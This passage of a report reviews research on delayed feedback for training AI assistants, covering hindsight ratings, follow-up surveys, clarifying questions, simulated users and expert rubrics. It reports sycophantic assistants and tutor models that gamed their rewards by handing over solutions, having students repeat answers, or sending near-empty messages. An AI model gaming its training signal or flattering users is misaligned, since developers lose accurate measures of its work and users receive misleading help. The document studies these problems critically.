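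This is good evidence that raters judge better when they know the result, but it is little evidence of how their judgments change as time passes. The typical participant finished the study in just under five minutes, and nobody spent their own savings or lived with the purchase.

The training labels also came from an AI model rather than people. In a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the AI model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

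RLHS corrected false optimism about a fact that the chatbot could look up. The honest chatbot did not have to give an unwelcome opinion about a quarrel or a business plan, and people liked it almost as much as the other chatbot from the start. On a test of how far a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the ordinary RLHF version 0.700 and the RLHS version 0.667. That improvement is small, so it is only weak evidence that hindsight labels would make an assistant franker in general.

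### Outcomes the buyer does not see

Even in this simple shop, a buyer learns only about the item they bought. In another of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them for $950 and option B has them for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only A, so the customer buys it. The dishwasher arrives with adjustable racks, so the customer has no reason to complain, despite having paid $180 more than necessary.

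Liang and colleagues call this limited information "partial hindsight", and they also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything. A simulation can provide oracle hindsight because the developer controls what the rater sees, whereas a real customer would have to look up the other dishwashers after buying one.

People who buy nothing learn even less. In one test, no television had 8K resolution, and the RLHS chatbot said so. A customer who believes it buys nothing and never sees the bad purchase that the honest answer prevented. Likewise, a user who gives up the three-day antidepressant schedule never has the withdrawal symptoms. A simulation could help by showing the rater what would have happened after each response.

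### Asking raters to imagine the future

An easier option is to ask raters to imagine the later outcome themselves. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 161 people with jobs such as teaching, coaching and human resources to rank four replies to a person struggling with self-discipline. Two replies came from Reddit, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. The raters ranked the replies overall, then ranked them again while imagining that the person followed the advice for several months.

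The two AI models did about equally well in the overall ranking. In the long-term ranking, GPT-4o was slightly but not significantly ahead of GPT-5, and both models had a larger lead over the Reddit replies. When another 49 raters ranked edited versions of such replies, AI-polished human advice came first overall, but AI-polished GPT-4o advice came first for long-term benefit.

Rewording the question can therefore change the ranking somewhat, and a developer could do this easily. But an instruction to think ahead cannot give raters facts they lack. For example, a rater who does not know the usual sales rate will still picture a successful lunch-box shop. Nobody in these studies followed the advice, so there was no way to check which ranking was more accurate.

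### Asking the same user two days later

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that detects when someone is discussing one of nine practical topics, such as travel or homework, with a chatbot and asks for an immediate rating. If a related email later appears in the user's Gmail account, BITE shows the conversation again and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

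Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework.

| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
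| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Some participants changed their minds after checking an answer. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described before a colleague pointed out that it no longer applied. Checking could also raise a rating. After a conversation about a school project, a teaching assistant consulted several papers and decided that the chatbot's answer was more relevant and accurate than it had first seemed.

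The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the revisions came from only eight people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report a p-value of 0.068 for clarity, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would have a 6.8% chance of occurring if there were no real tendency. If their test had treated all 29 downward revisions as independent, the p-value would have been less than one in 100 million.

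The usual approximation for this test gives the reported figure when four people's average ratings all fall. It also gives 0.083, the p-value for harmfulness, when three people's averages all rise by the same amount. The test therefore appears to compare participants' averages, which is sensible because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. But the approximation is unreliable for such small groups, and exact calculations would give 0.125 for the four people and 0.25 for the three.

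Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). That result comes from at most eight people, and five independent tests on scales with no real change would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

The initial ratings may also explain why some ratings moved in only one direction. If people first gave an answer full marks for clarity and the lowest mark for harmfulness, any later change had to make the answer look worse, even if it happened only because they were less careful the second time. BITE shows that a developer can collect delayed ratings during everyday use, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much they differ from immediate ones.

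### Why a falling rating is not evidence of undervaluation

Suppose a user gives the encouraging reply 5 points at first and 3 points a month later. If her later rating is the better guide, she initially overvalued that reply. But this doesn't show that she would have undervalued the frank reply. Her rating of the frank reply might have dropped from 3 points to 1, leaving the gap between the two replies unchanged, or it might have stayed at 3, closing the gap. BITE cannot distinguish these cases because each user saw only one reply.

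In the trial *Nurse management of minor problems in primary care emergencies*, patients rated their care from 0 to 10 as they left and again a month later. The average fell from 9.81 to 8.8 in the nurse-led group and from 9.33 to 8.6 in the control group, so most of the drop was common to both. Without the control group, the drop might have suggested that patients had at first overrated nurse-led care. Only the change in the gap between the groups, from 0.48 to 0.2 points, bears on which kind of care the patients preferred.

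Ratings don't always fall. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over repeated sessions rated it as increasingly competent, while their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed the same. However, they were rating new sessions rather than reconsidering old ones.

The shopping study did compare two chatbots, and the honest one gained a clear lead once people knew the outcome. It gained that lead because the other chatbot's rating fell sharply. The honest chatbot's own rating rose by only 0.02 points, and people had not disliked it initially, so the experiment doesn't show whether people come to like a response that first annoyed them.

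In a trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem reported lower well-being than people who had talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, that difference had disappeared. A developer who measured only immediate well-being would have rated the personal conversations lower because of a temporary difference, but would not have missed a delayed benefit, since those conversations brought no later gain.

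A direct test would randomly give people frank or encouraging replies to their own plans, ask them to rate the replies immediately, and ask again after they had acted. If the frank replies were rated lower at first but as high or higher later, the immediate ratings would have undervalued them.

### Who answers, and what they remember

Later ratings come only from people who reply. About 95% of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial returned after two to three weeks, but they belonged to a paid research panel. In *Quality of Childbirth Care in Women Undergoing Labour*, 248 women rated their care after three days, 90 did so again after 15 days, and 83 after a year.

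Dropout from a follow-up survey can hide the harm a developer is looking for. Suppose 100 people launch shops after an encouraging reply. Eighty fail and would now rate the reply 2 out of 5, while 20 succeed and would rate it 5. If everyone answered the survey, the average rating would be 2.6. If only a quarter of those who failed and three quarters of those who succeeded answer, the average is 3.3.

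People who are asked again later may not remember what they originally thought. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. They had little at stake, and a user may remember advice about her own savings better. Still, if people lose track of a choice within moments, some of the changes BITE recorded after two days may be inconsistency rather than second thoughts based on experience. BITE reduces this problem by showing the original conversation again.

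The second rating may also measure something different. According to *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals*, most studies find that patients give lower ratings after a longer delay. The paper also describes research in which satisfaction straight after a visit depended partly on how the doctor and patient got on, while satisfaction weeks later depended partly on whether symptoms had improved. The later rating therefore partly reflects the outcome, as a developer would want, but a doctor can also get a lower rating because an illness was hard to treat.

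### Luck, hindsight bias and rare disasters

Outcomes depend on luck as well as advice. Suppose the assistant frankly and correctly tells people that four in five shops like theirs fail. Of 100 people who receive this reply and launch anyway, about 20 will succeed, and they may say that the assistant was wrong. This error averages out if developers collect enough labels. A simulation can also average it out for a single decision, because the world model can run that decision many times.

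Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a result was more predictable than it was. It pushes everyone who had a bad result towards blaming the advice, so averaging over many raters does not remove it. An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to warn against every risk, including those worth taking. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this bias from a real improvement in their participants' judgment.

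Comparisons collected after the outcome can also underweight rare disasters. Suppose one response saves 99 users a minute each and costs the hundredth user her savings. If all 100 users compare it with a safer response once they know what happened to them, 99 prefer the risky one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the risky response 4.6 points higher, although the one loss may outweigh all the small gains, because the labels record how many users were better off but not by how much. A developer would need to show each rater the whole range of possible outcomes, or ask users how much they gained or lost.

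### Finding out that something happened

The developer can ask a question at the right moment only if it knows that the user has acted. BITE looks for emails on the same topic as an earlier conversation. It accepts a match only if more than half of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both. A booking confirmation with 100 distinct words cannot match a conversation with 300, because at most a third of the combined words could appear in both. The extension also misses anything that happens in person or leaves no email.

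Better detection would require more of the user's private data. BITE stores a record of the user's browsing on their own computer and asks permission each time before sharing the part between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. To follow up on the lunch-box plan, a developer might need to see the shop's accounts.

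Even a user who shares everything may never connect a later harm with the assistant. Sharma and colleagues counted users as regretting actions influenced by an assistant only if the users made that connection themselves, because people often regret things for other reasons. Users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve of the conversations that led to them, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that approval of a sycophantic assistant persisted over three weeks. The participant who had passed on the outdated workplace policy learned of the mistake only because a colleague happened to know the policy was out of date. A simulation could show a rater harms that the user would never notice, but only if the world model can predict them.

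## Judging whole conversations and rewarding what users can do afterwards

Some delayed benefits appear within minutes, and a developer can measure those without predicting months of someone's life. The simplest example is a clarifying question, which requires the user to send an extra message but improves the assistant's next reply. A single-turn comparison ends before the assistant has written that reply.

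### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

Suppose five people ask an assistant, "Who won the football final last year?" Three mean soccer and two mean American football. One response names the soccer champions, and another asks which sport the person means. A rater who was thinking of soccer will probably choose the first response because it fully answers their question.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that labels like this one teach assistants to guess what users mean. They therefore labelled a question by simulating the answers it would lead to:

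1. They took the different answers that human annotators had given to the same request, and created a simulated user for each.
2. Each simulated user replied to the clarifying question as someone expecting that answer would.
3. The assistant then answered each user.
4. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied straight away.

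In the football example, the direct answer scores 0.6. The question scores 1 if the assistant then answers all five people correctly, and 0.8 if it gets one wrong. If all five had meant soccer, both responses could have scored 1. Zhang and colleagues broke ties in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

They tested the method on questions people had typed into Google. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well an assistant's answers matched the full set of expected answers. Every assistant in the table asked a question before answering.

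| Model | No preference training | Single-turn reward model | Simulated later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model had learned from 3.8 million preferences but clearly helped only Llama 2. Simulating the later answers added another 4.4 to 5.6 points. Part of that gain may have come from the simulated labels' similarity to the test, since both compared answers with annotators' answers, while the reward model had learned from general conversations. Looking ahead was not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues scored each question by how probable it made the expected answers, Llama 2 reached only 27.2, slightly less than with the single-turn reward model.

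A clarifying question is useful only if the assistant can use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Afterwards they did so 68% and 71% of the time. But even when they correctly chose to ask, they reached the right answer only 28% and 18% of the time. Some of their questions were about the wrong thing, and they sometimes misused the replies. A rater who saw only a sensible question from one of these models would overvalue it, though the same question might deserve a much higher rating if a better model had asked it.

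### Comparing whole conversations

Raters can also read two complete conversations and pick the better one. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can tell whether an assistant should have asked a question until they see how the user reacted and what the assistant did next. Their example is a seller whose opening price looks far too high but turns out to be part of a successful negotiation.

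Their main test used simulated lessons in which one model played the teacher and another the student, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the rater. The researchers also trained teachers on single-turn labels, for which the rater compared two replies and had to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation. With the same training algorithm, the larger teacher trained on whole conversations won 82% of comparisons against its single-turn counterpart, while the smaller one won only 55%. A new algorithm raised these figures to 95% and 72%.

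This is some evidence that seeing the rest of a conversation works better than trying to imagine it. It is not evidence about learning, because the instructions to the AI rater defined a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear and enthusiastic presentation and students who felt free to ask questions. The rater could see the student's last message, but its instructions did not ask it to check whether the student had learned anything. Gemini Ultra supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the teachers were trained on the preferences of the same model that judged them.

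*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,459 sets of human judgments on conversations that mix text and images, covering both single turns and whole conversations. Reward models learned the turn-level preferences better than the conversation-level ones. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns, and much less often on whole conversations. In some conversations, each of the assistant's replies scored well even though the conversation drifted away from what the user wanted and left out an important step. Adding up the turn-level scores would not have given the right verdict on those conversations.

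One label for a ten-turn conversation also brings back the problem of credit assignment, because it does not show which reply to change.

Raters who judge a whole conversation still can't see what happens after it ends. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated eight rounds of flattery about their own quarrels higher than eight rounds of criticism. A rater who read eight friendly exchanges about launching a lunch-box shop would know more about the user's plan than a rater who read one, but neither would know whether the shop made money.

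### Scoring one reply by simulated later turns

It is possible to score a single reply and still look at what follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had a language model play the user and continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reply's score was the average result:

score of a reply = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference, for example by running the finished program. An AI judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A setting called the window limits how many later turns the simulation covers.

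In one case, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the function immediately but, unasked, also made it convert the text to lower case and delete common words such as "the". The other asked which options the user wanted. An AI judge scoring only helpfulness preferred the first reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since the first produced the wrong program and the second produced none. With two or three simulated turns, the question scored far higher, because the assistant went on to write exactly what the user needed.

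Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement using the original model, the newly trained model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The model instructed to ask questions asked many unnecessary ones, and people finished 15.6% faster with the trained model than with it.

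People also rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of both question-asking assistants rose. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Approval can change within a single sitting, so even a slightly later rating may be more informative than one after the first reply. But participants judged their own documents, and nobody independently checked whether the posts and stories were better, so apart from the time saved, these results still measure immediate approval.

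The training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% before training, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

### Why a longer prompt is not a longer horizon

Developers sometimes include earlier turns of a conversation in their preference data, which sounds like a similar remedy. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on preferences about isolated requests with training on preferences about replies that came after earlier turns. Including the earlier turns raised scores by 0.7 points on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test, but did not improve scores on single-turn tests.

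The small gain isn't evidence against looking further ahead, because the earlier turns come before the reply. In the notation from the start of this report, they lengthen the prompt x, but the label still compares only y₁ with y₂, not what follows them. The rater learns what the lunch-box user has already said about her savings, but not what she will do next.

Context can still improve a rater's forecast, for example by showing that a pupil has already failed to use two hints. The experiment by He and colleagues used AI raters and mostly tested single replies, so it could hardly have detected this benefit of context.

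### A tutor that earns more by telling

Tutoring seems well suited to simulation, because a developer can test a simulated student after the lesson. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor in this way. After each conversation, the student, a small language model, tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in front of it. The reward was

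reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

AI judges rejected a conversation if the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful. λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose the student answers correctly in 90% of attempts after being told the solution and 60% after hints. With no penalty, telling earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6, so telling earns more as long as the penalty λ is below 0.3. The trained tutors' behaviour largely matched this calculation.

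| Tutor | Rise in the student's success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The λ = 0 reward depended only on how the student did after the lesson, not on human preferences, yet training with it tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away. A later measurement corrects undervaluation only if it measures the benefit in question, and a test taken with the solution in view measures copying. Similarly, the Turkish pupils who used a plain chatbot did well in practice but badly in the exam.

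The penalty helps, but the developer must choose how much student success to give up for fewer revealed answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the adjustable λ as an advantage because different developers can choose different balances. The student's results don't show which balance produces the most learning.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test instead. To make it more like a real exam, their training method, EDUARDO, has the student solve a new problem that needs the same solution method, without seeing what the tutor said. The word "(hidden)" replaces each of the tutor's messages in the conversation, so only the student's own notes remain.

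In one pair of problems, the lesson is to find m² − 2m + 1, where m is a solution of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The answer is 8, because m² − 2m equals 7. On the test, the student must find r² − 5r + 10, where r is a solution of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The answer is 14. The student can reuse the method of substituting for the first two terms, but not the answer from the lesson.

The student, again a small language model, makes 16 attempts at the test problem without a lesson and 16 after it. If it improves, its learning counts as

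gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

"Before" and "after" are the shares of attempts that were correct. The student solved the second equation problem in 6 of its 16 attempts before any lesson. If a lesson raises that to 11, the gain is 5/16 divided by 10/16, or 0.5. On an easier problem, a rise from 12 to 14 would also count as 0.5, so the tutor is rewarded as much for helping with hard problems as with easy ones. If the student gets worse, the gain is the change in share, undivided, so a fall from 6 to 4 counts as −0.125.

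The tutor receives this gain only if the conversation passes two checks by an AI judge, which Macina and colleagues call gates:

- Everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not leave a student's mistake standing.
- The tutor must not hand over the solution. It fails if it states the answer first, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do.

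A conversation that fails either gate earns −0.2, however much the student improved. A tutor that turns the solution into a question still fails the second gate. For 3x + 7 = 22, "What do you get if you subtract 7 from both sides?" would fail as an opening message, while "Where would you start?" would pass. The reward also shrinks if the tutor's messages or its private reasoning are too long.

The researchers trained tutors of four sizes with the same settings. Training raised the student's gain with the largest tutor from 0.22 to 0.29, but the tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after. A separate reward model for teaching quality compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a lesson. After training, the share of comparisons the largest tutor won rose from 82% to 89% on one set of lessons but fell from 84% to 82% on another.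 The smallest tutor improved much more on the first set, from 30% to 78%.

The tutor also asked students to justify their steps more often. These requests rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, although the reward did not explicitly include them. They get students to write reasoning in their own words, and what students write is the only part of the lesson they can still see during the test.

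### Equal gains from teaching and telling

To find out what each part of the method contributed, Macina and colleagues removed one part at a time from the smallest tutor's training.

| Training | Student's gain | Gave away the solution | Won against the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
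| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable. That tutor's reasoning often ran so long that the student received an empty message, which cannot reveal an answer.

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet the student learned about as much. The new problem and the hidden messages had removed the reward for giving away the solution but had not penalized it, so training did not eliminate it. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences between the rows mean little.

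The gains may be equal because the simulated student is a poor measure of teaching and improves by about the same amount whatever happens in the lesson. Tutors that gave away the answer in 83 to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the student's own attempts. Another possible explanation is that a clear solution sometimes teaches as well as a series of hints, as it did in some of the trials with human learners. In that case, the gate against handing over solutions sometimes rules out good teaching. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the case for the gate rests on research with people rather than on the simulated gains.

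Training a tutor against a test can also teach it to get round the test. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that the answer appeared in the part of the conversation that stayed visible. Others sent messages with almost no content and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone. The final rules for the judge forbid both.

### Help that pays off after the last problem

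A human tutor gradually withdraws support, first working through a problem with the student and later letting the student try one alone. The largest EDUARDO tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of the training conversations. Each covered a single problem and ended with a test, but the benefits of withdrawing support come over several problems.

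Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a pupil to work alone lowers the gain on today's problem by 0.05 and raises it by 0.02 on each of the next ten. The total effect is +0.15. If the reward covers only today's problem, it is −0.05, and training removes the habit. If it also covers the next two problems, it is −0.01. It becomes positive only when it covers at least three later problems.

A short-sighted rater makes the same error, setting w to zero for everything after the test. Moving the measurement from the first reply to the end of the lesson let the tutor learn to ask for reasons, because the benefit appears within the lesson. Independent work comes just after the lesson, so it still isn't measured. A developer who extended training to a whole course might capture it but still miss effects that appear in later courses. At the US Air Force Academy, the teachers who most improved students'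 calculus grades were not the ones who most improved their performance in later courses.

The horizon can also include a user's effort but not the later benefits of that effort. Wu and colleagues subtract points for everything the user has to read and write. That is reasonable when someone is drafting a blog post, but someone learning to write wants some of that work as practice.

Encouragement stayed at about 2% of the EDUARDO tutor's moves after training, because a simulated student doesn't try harder when praised for its progress. A longer course with the same student would not fix this.

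### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Most of these methods depend on a language model behaving like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results.

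When the simulated user was a model simply told to act like a person, the trained assistant won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. Its rewards had risen during training only because it had adapted to that simulated user. When the simulated user was a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, the assistant won 58%. In further automated tests, a larger simulated user helped only if it had been trained on real messages.

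Role-playing is the most common method, and CollabLLM used it. The people in that study still preferred the trained assistant, so role-playing users can be useful. But a developer cannot assume that an assistant that improves with role-playing users will also improve with people.

Simulated users are mostly too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, supplied all the details at once and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake. They also gave higher ratings, and GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, while people compared with each other scored 92.7.

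One model trained on real users' messages scored only 62.0 on that index, although such training succeeded in the study by Suh and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks and measured different things. A simulated user can produce a better assistant without closely resembling people in every respect.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An assistant's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer.

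An overly patient simulated user makes delayed-benefit behaviour look better than it is, which is the opposite of a hasty rater's error. In the simple model with an immediate value i and a later value d, the rater gives d too little weight, whereas a simulated user who never gets annoyed overstates i. If being asked a question is 1 point unpleasant for real users and the answer gains them 0.8 points, the question leaves them worse off, but training with a user who doesn't mind questions would reward it. A simulated pupil likewise never gives up at the fifth hint or decides to copy the answer, as a real one might.

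A simulated lunch-box user might thank the assistant for its frank warning and order a small test batch, when the real user could close the window and ask another chatbot. The developer has to try the assistant with real people to learn how often that happens.

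## Expert criteria, and checking short-term measures against long-term trials

Trials with real people take weeks, while a developer may need to score thousands of replies in a day. A faster option is to keep judging one reply at a time, but to check whether it does something that experts already associate with later harm or benefit, rather than asking which reply is better. Raters then have less need to predict how a reply will affect the user later, because the experts who wrote the criteria have already tried to.

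### Scoring one reply against written criteria

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind. They released it in May and later extended it to models from September. They began by asking more than 30 psychologists which chatbot behaviours worried them most, then refined the answers with help from safety staff at AI companies and from lawyers involved in court cases over young people's deaths. Under the resulting code, developers should not let chatbots pass for human, manufacture intimacy or prolong conversations needlessly.

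The benchmark has 969 opening messages. A third come unchanged from real conversations with ChatGPT, and AI models rewrote the rest from real messages. An AI judge checks whether each reply breaks particular requirements, making 3,147 checks in all. The requirement closest to honest disagreement forbids deference. The judge first looks for a claim by the user that a knowledgeable person would question, then decides whether the reply went along with it.

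The encouraging reply to the lunch-box plan would fail this check because its launch tips assume that one visitor in five will buy something. The frank reply would pass. The criterion doesn't include the usual sales rate, but it gives the rater a reason to look it up. In the simple model, this raises w, the weight on later value, much as experience did for the teachers who compared tutoring replies.

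Criteria can also penalise useful behaviour. Under the rule against prolonging conversations, "Try it and let me know!" is a violation, and so is withholding information that the assistant could give at once. An adviser who suggests a test batch and asks to hear the result could break this rule, as could a tutor who gives a hint instead of the answer. Huang and colleagues left homework and most other tasks out of the benchmark, so this doesn't affect their results, but a developer could not apply the same rule to a tutor.

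Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 13.8% for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, released 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both outperform Grok 4.7 on general tests of ability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference.

The scores are better for ranking models than for labelling single replies. Three AI judges from different companies ranked the models almost identically. But when six people checked the main judge's verdicts, they agreed with it only 70% of the time on both deference and flattery, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time on deference and 90% on flattery. Slightly rewording a user's message also changed the verdict on the model's reply in 22% of comparisons. These errors partly average out over thousands of checks, but a developer who trained on the verdicts would reward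 or penalise individual replies, sometimes wrongly.

For Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics for harmful advice and graded sample replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). A small model trained on these grades told safe from harmful replies 96% of the time, but gave the exact grade only 70% of the time. Using this model, the researchers found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages. Yet the advice did not improve people's well-being, so a reply can meet an expert standard for avoiding harm without benefiting the person who receives it.

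### Whether the first reply predicts later ones

A check on one reply is more useful if it also predicts how the assistant will behave later. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does, using 90 opening messages and three models. A simulated user continued each of the 270 conversations for three more exchanges, and judges checked the new replies against the same requirements.

When the first reply broke a requirement, the model broke it again in at least one of the next three replies 82.4% of the time. When the first reply was clean, the figure was 45.9%. This supports using single-turn checks, since the first reply helped predict the next three. After an early violation, the violation rate stayed close to 68% at each later turn.

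A first reply that meets the requirements is still weak evidence that later replies will too. If half of all first replies broke a requirement, then out of 100 cases, 41 would have both an early and a later violation and 23 would have only a later one. Checking only the first reply would therefore miss about 36% of the cases with later violations. The link between early and later violations may also come partly from the opening messages, because an opening message that invites flattery may set up a conversation that keeps inviting it.

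Huang and colleagues also tested models on 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been clean but a later one had not. Each model had to reply at every turn. The models ranked broadly as they had on opening messages alone, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th.

Both tests show whether a behaviour recurs, but they don't show whether it harms anyone. Huang and colleagues describe the behaviours as precursors of harm and say that measuring the harm would require observing users over time.

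### A mode that users choose

Some developers' published standards already refer to users' longer-term interests. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and to encourage only reliance that users would endorse on reflection. This is close to judging behaviour by whether users later endorse it, but stating the aim doesn't provide a way to measure it.

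Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant. A concierge would carry out requests, a collaborator would think them through with the user, and a coach would challenge the user when it matters. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or change its role.

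Of the proposed training signals, the easiest to collect is a set of markers that psychologists link to well-being and that a rater can find in one reply. For the user who keeps asking whether her romantic interest is just busy, a reply could earn credit for helping her tolerate not knowing, inviting her to consider the other person's point of view, or comforting her without endorsing her theory. Researchers would still have to check whether replies with these markers lead to better outcomes.

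A more expensive signal comes from a value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The developer can add a bonus to each reply according to how the prediction changes:

bonus = γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

Φ is the predicted value and γ is the weight on the next step, here set to 1. Suppose the user's predicted chance of reaching a clear view of her situation is 0.4. A frank question upsets her and lowers the chance to 0.3, but her answer raises it to 0.6. The bonuses for these two steps are −0.1 and +0.3. If the developer sets Φ to 0 at the end, the last bonus is −0.6 and the total is −0.4. Any other route from the same start would also total −0.4, so the bonuses can speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall, but the main reward must still come from a real outcome.

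The signal that takes the most effort to collect is a comparison between whole series of conversations. The developer would prefer a series that ended in clarity to one that ended with the user saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer wouldn't have to decide which reply was responsible, but somebody would have to collect the outcomes over weeks or months.

### Paternalism, privacy and feasibility

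Critics could object that a company that trains an assistant for users' well-being has to decide what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and remain free to leave. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want those audited too. Letting users choose in advance is a reasonable answer to much of the objection. The lunch-box user could ask for a coach before she knows how it will respond to her plan, just as people hire a trainer knowing they will sometimes resent the exercises.

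This freedom to choose also limits how much the mode can achieve, since people who most want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered participants three unlabelled styles, more than half chose the sycophantic one. Some people would also find a coach intrusive, so Anderson and colleagues would leave ordinary preference training as the default. Their proposal would therefore not correct any undervaluation in the assistant that most people use.

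A cheaper alternative is to change the product instead of the training, for example by adding a coach button that gives the ordinary model different instructions. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep working against such instructions. But Naveed and Fain found that instructions can have a considerable effect when they told a model to put accuracy first. Nobody has compared changing the product with changing the training over months of use.

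Measuring later outcomes also raises a privacy problem, because follow-up questions would cover people's relationships, health and money. Anderson and colleagues propose that users opt in and that developers collect as little data as possible. They add that developers already train on measures such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without any audit. But they also want the assistant to notice patterns such as lost sleep, rising distress and repeated requests for reassurance. It could notice these only by keeping track of a user's private life, which is hard to reconcile with collecting very little data.

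Follow-up data may also be too sparse and noisy for training. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, then for training if they prove valid. Developers would still want a faster measure for everyday decisions, and they would need to check whether it predicts the follow-up results.

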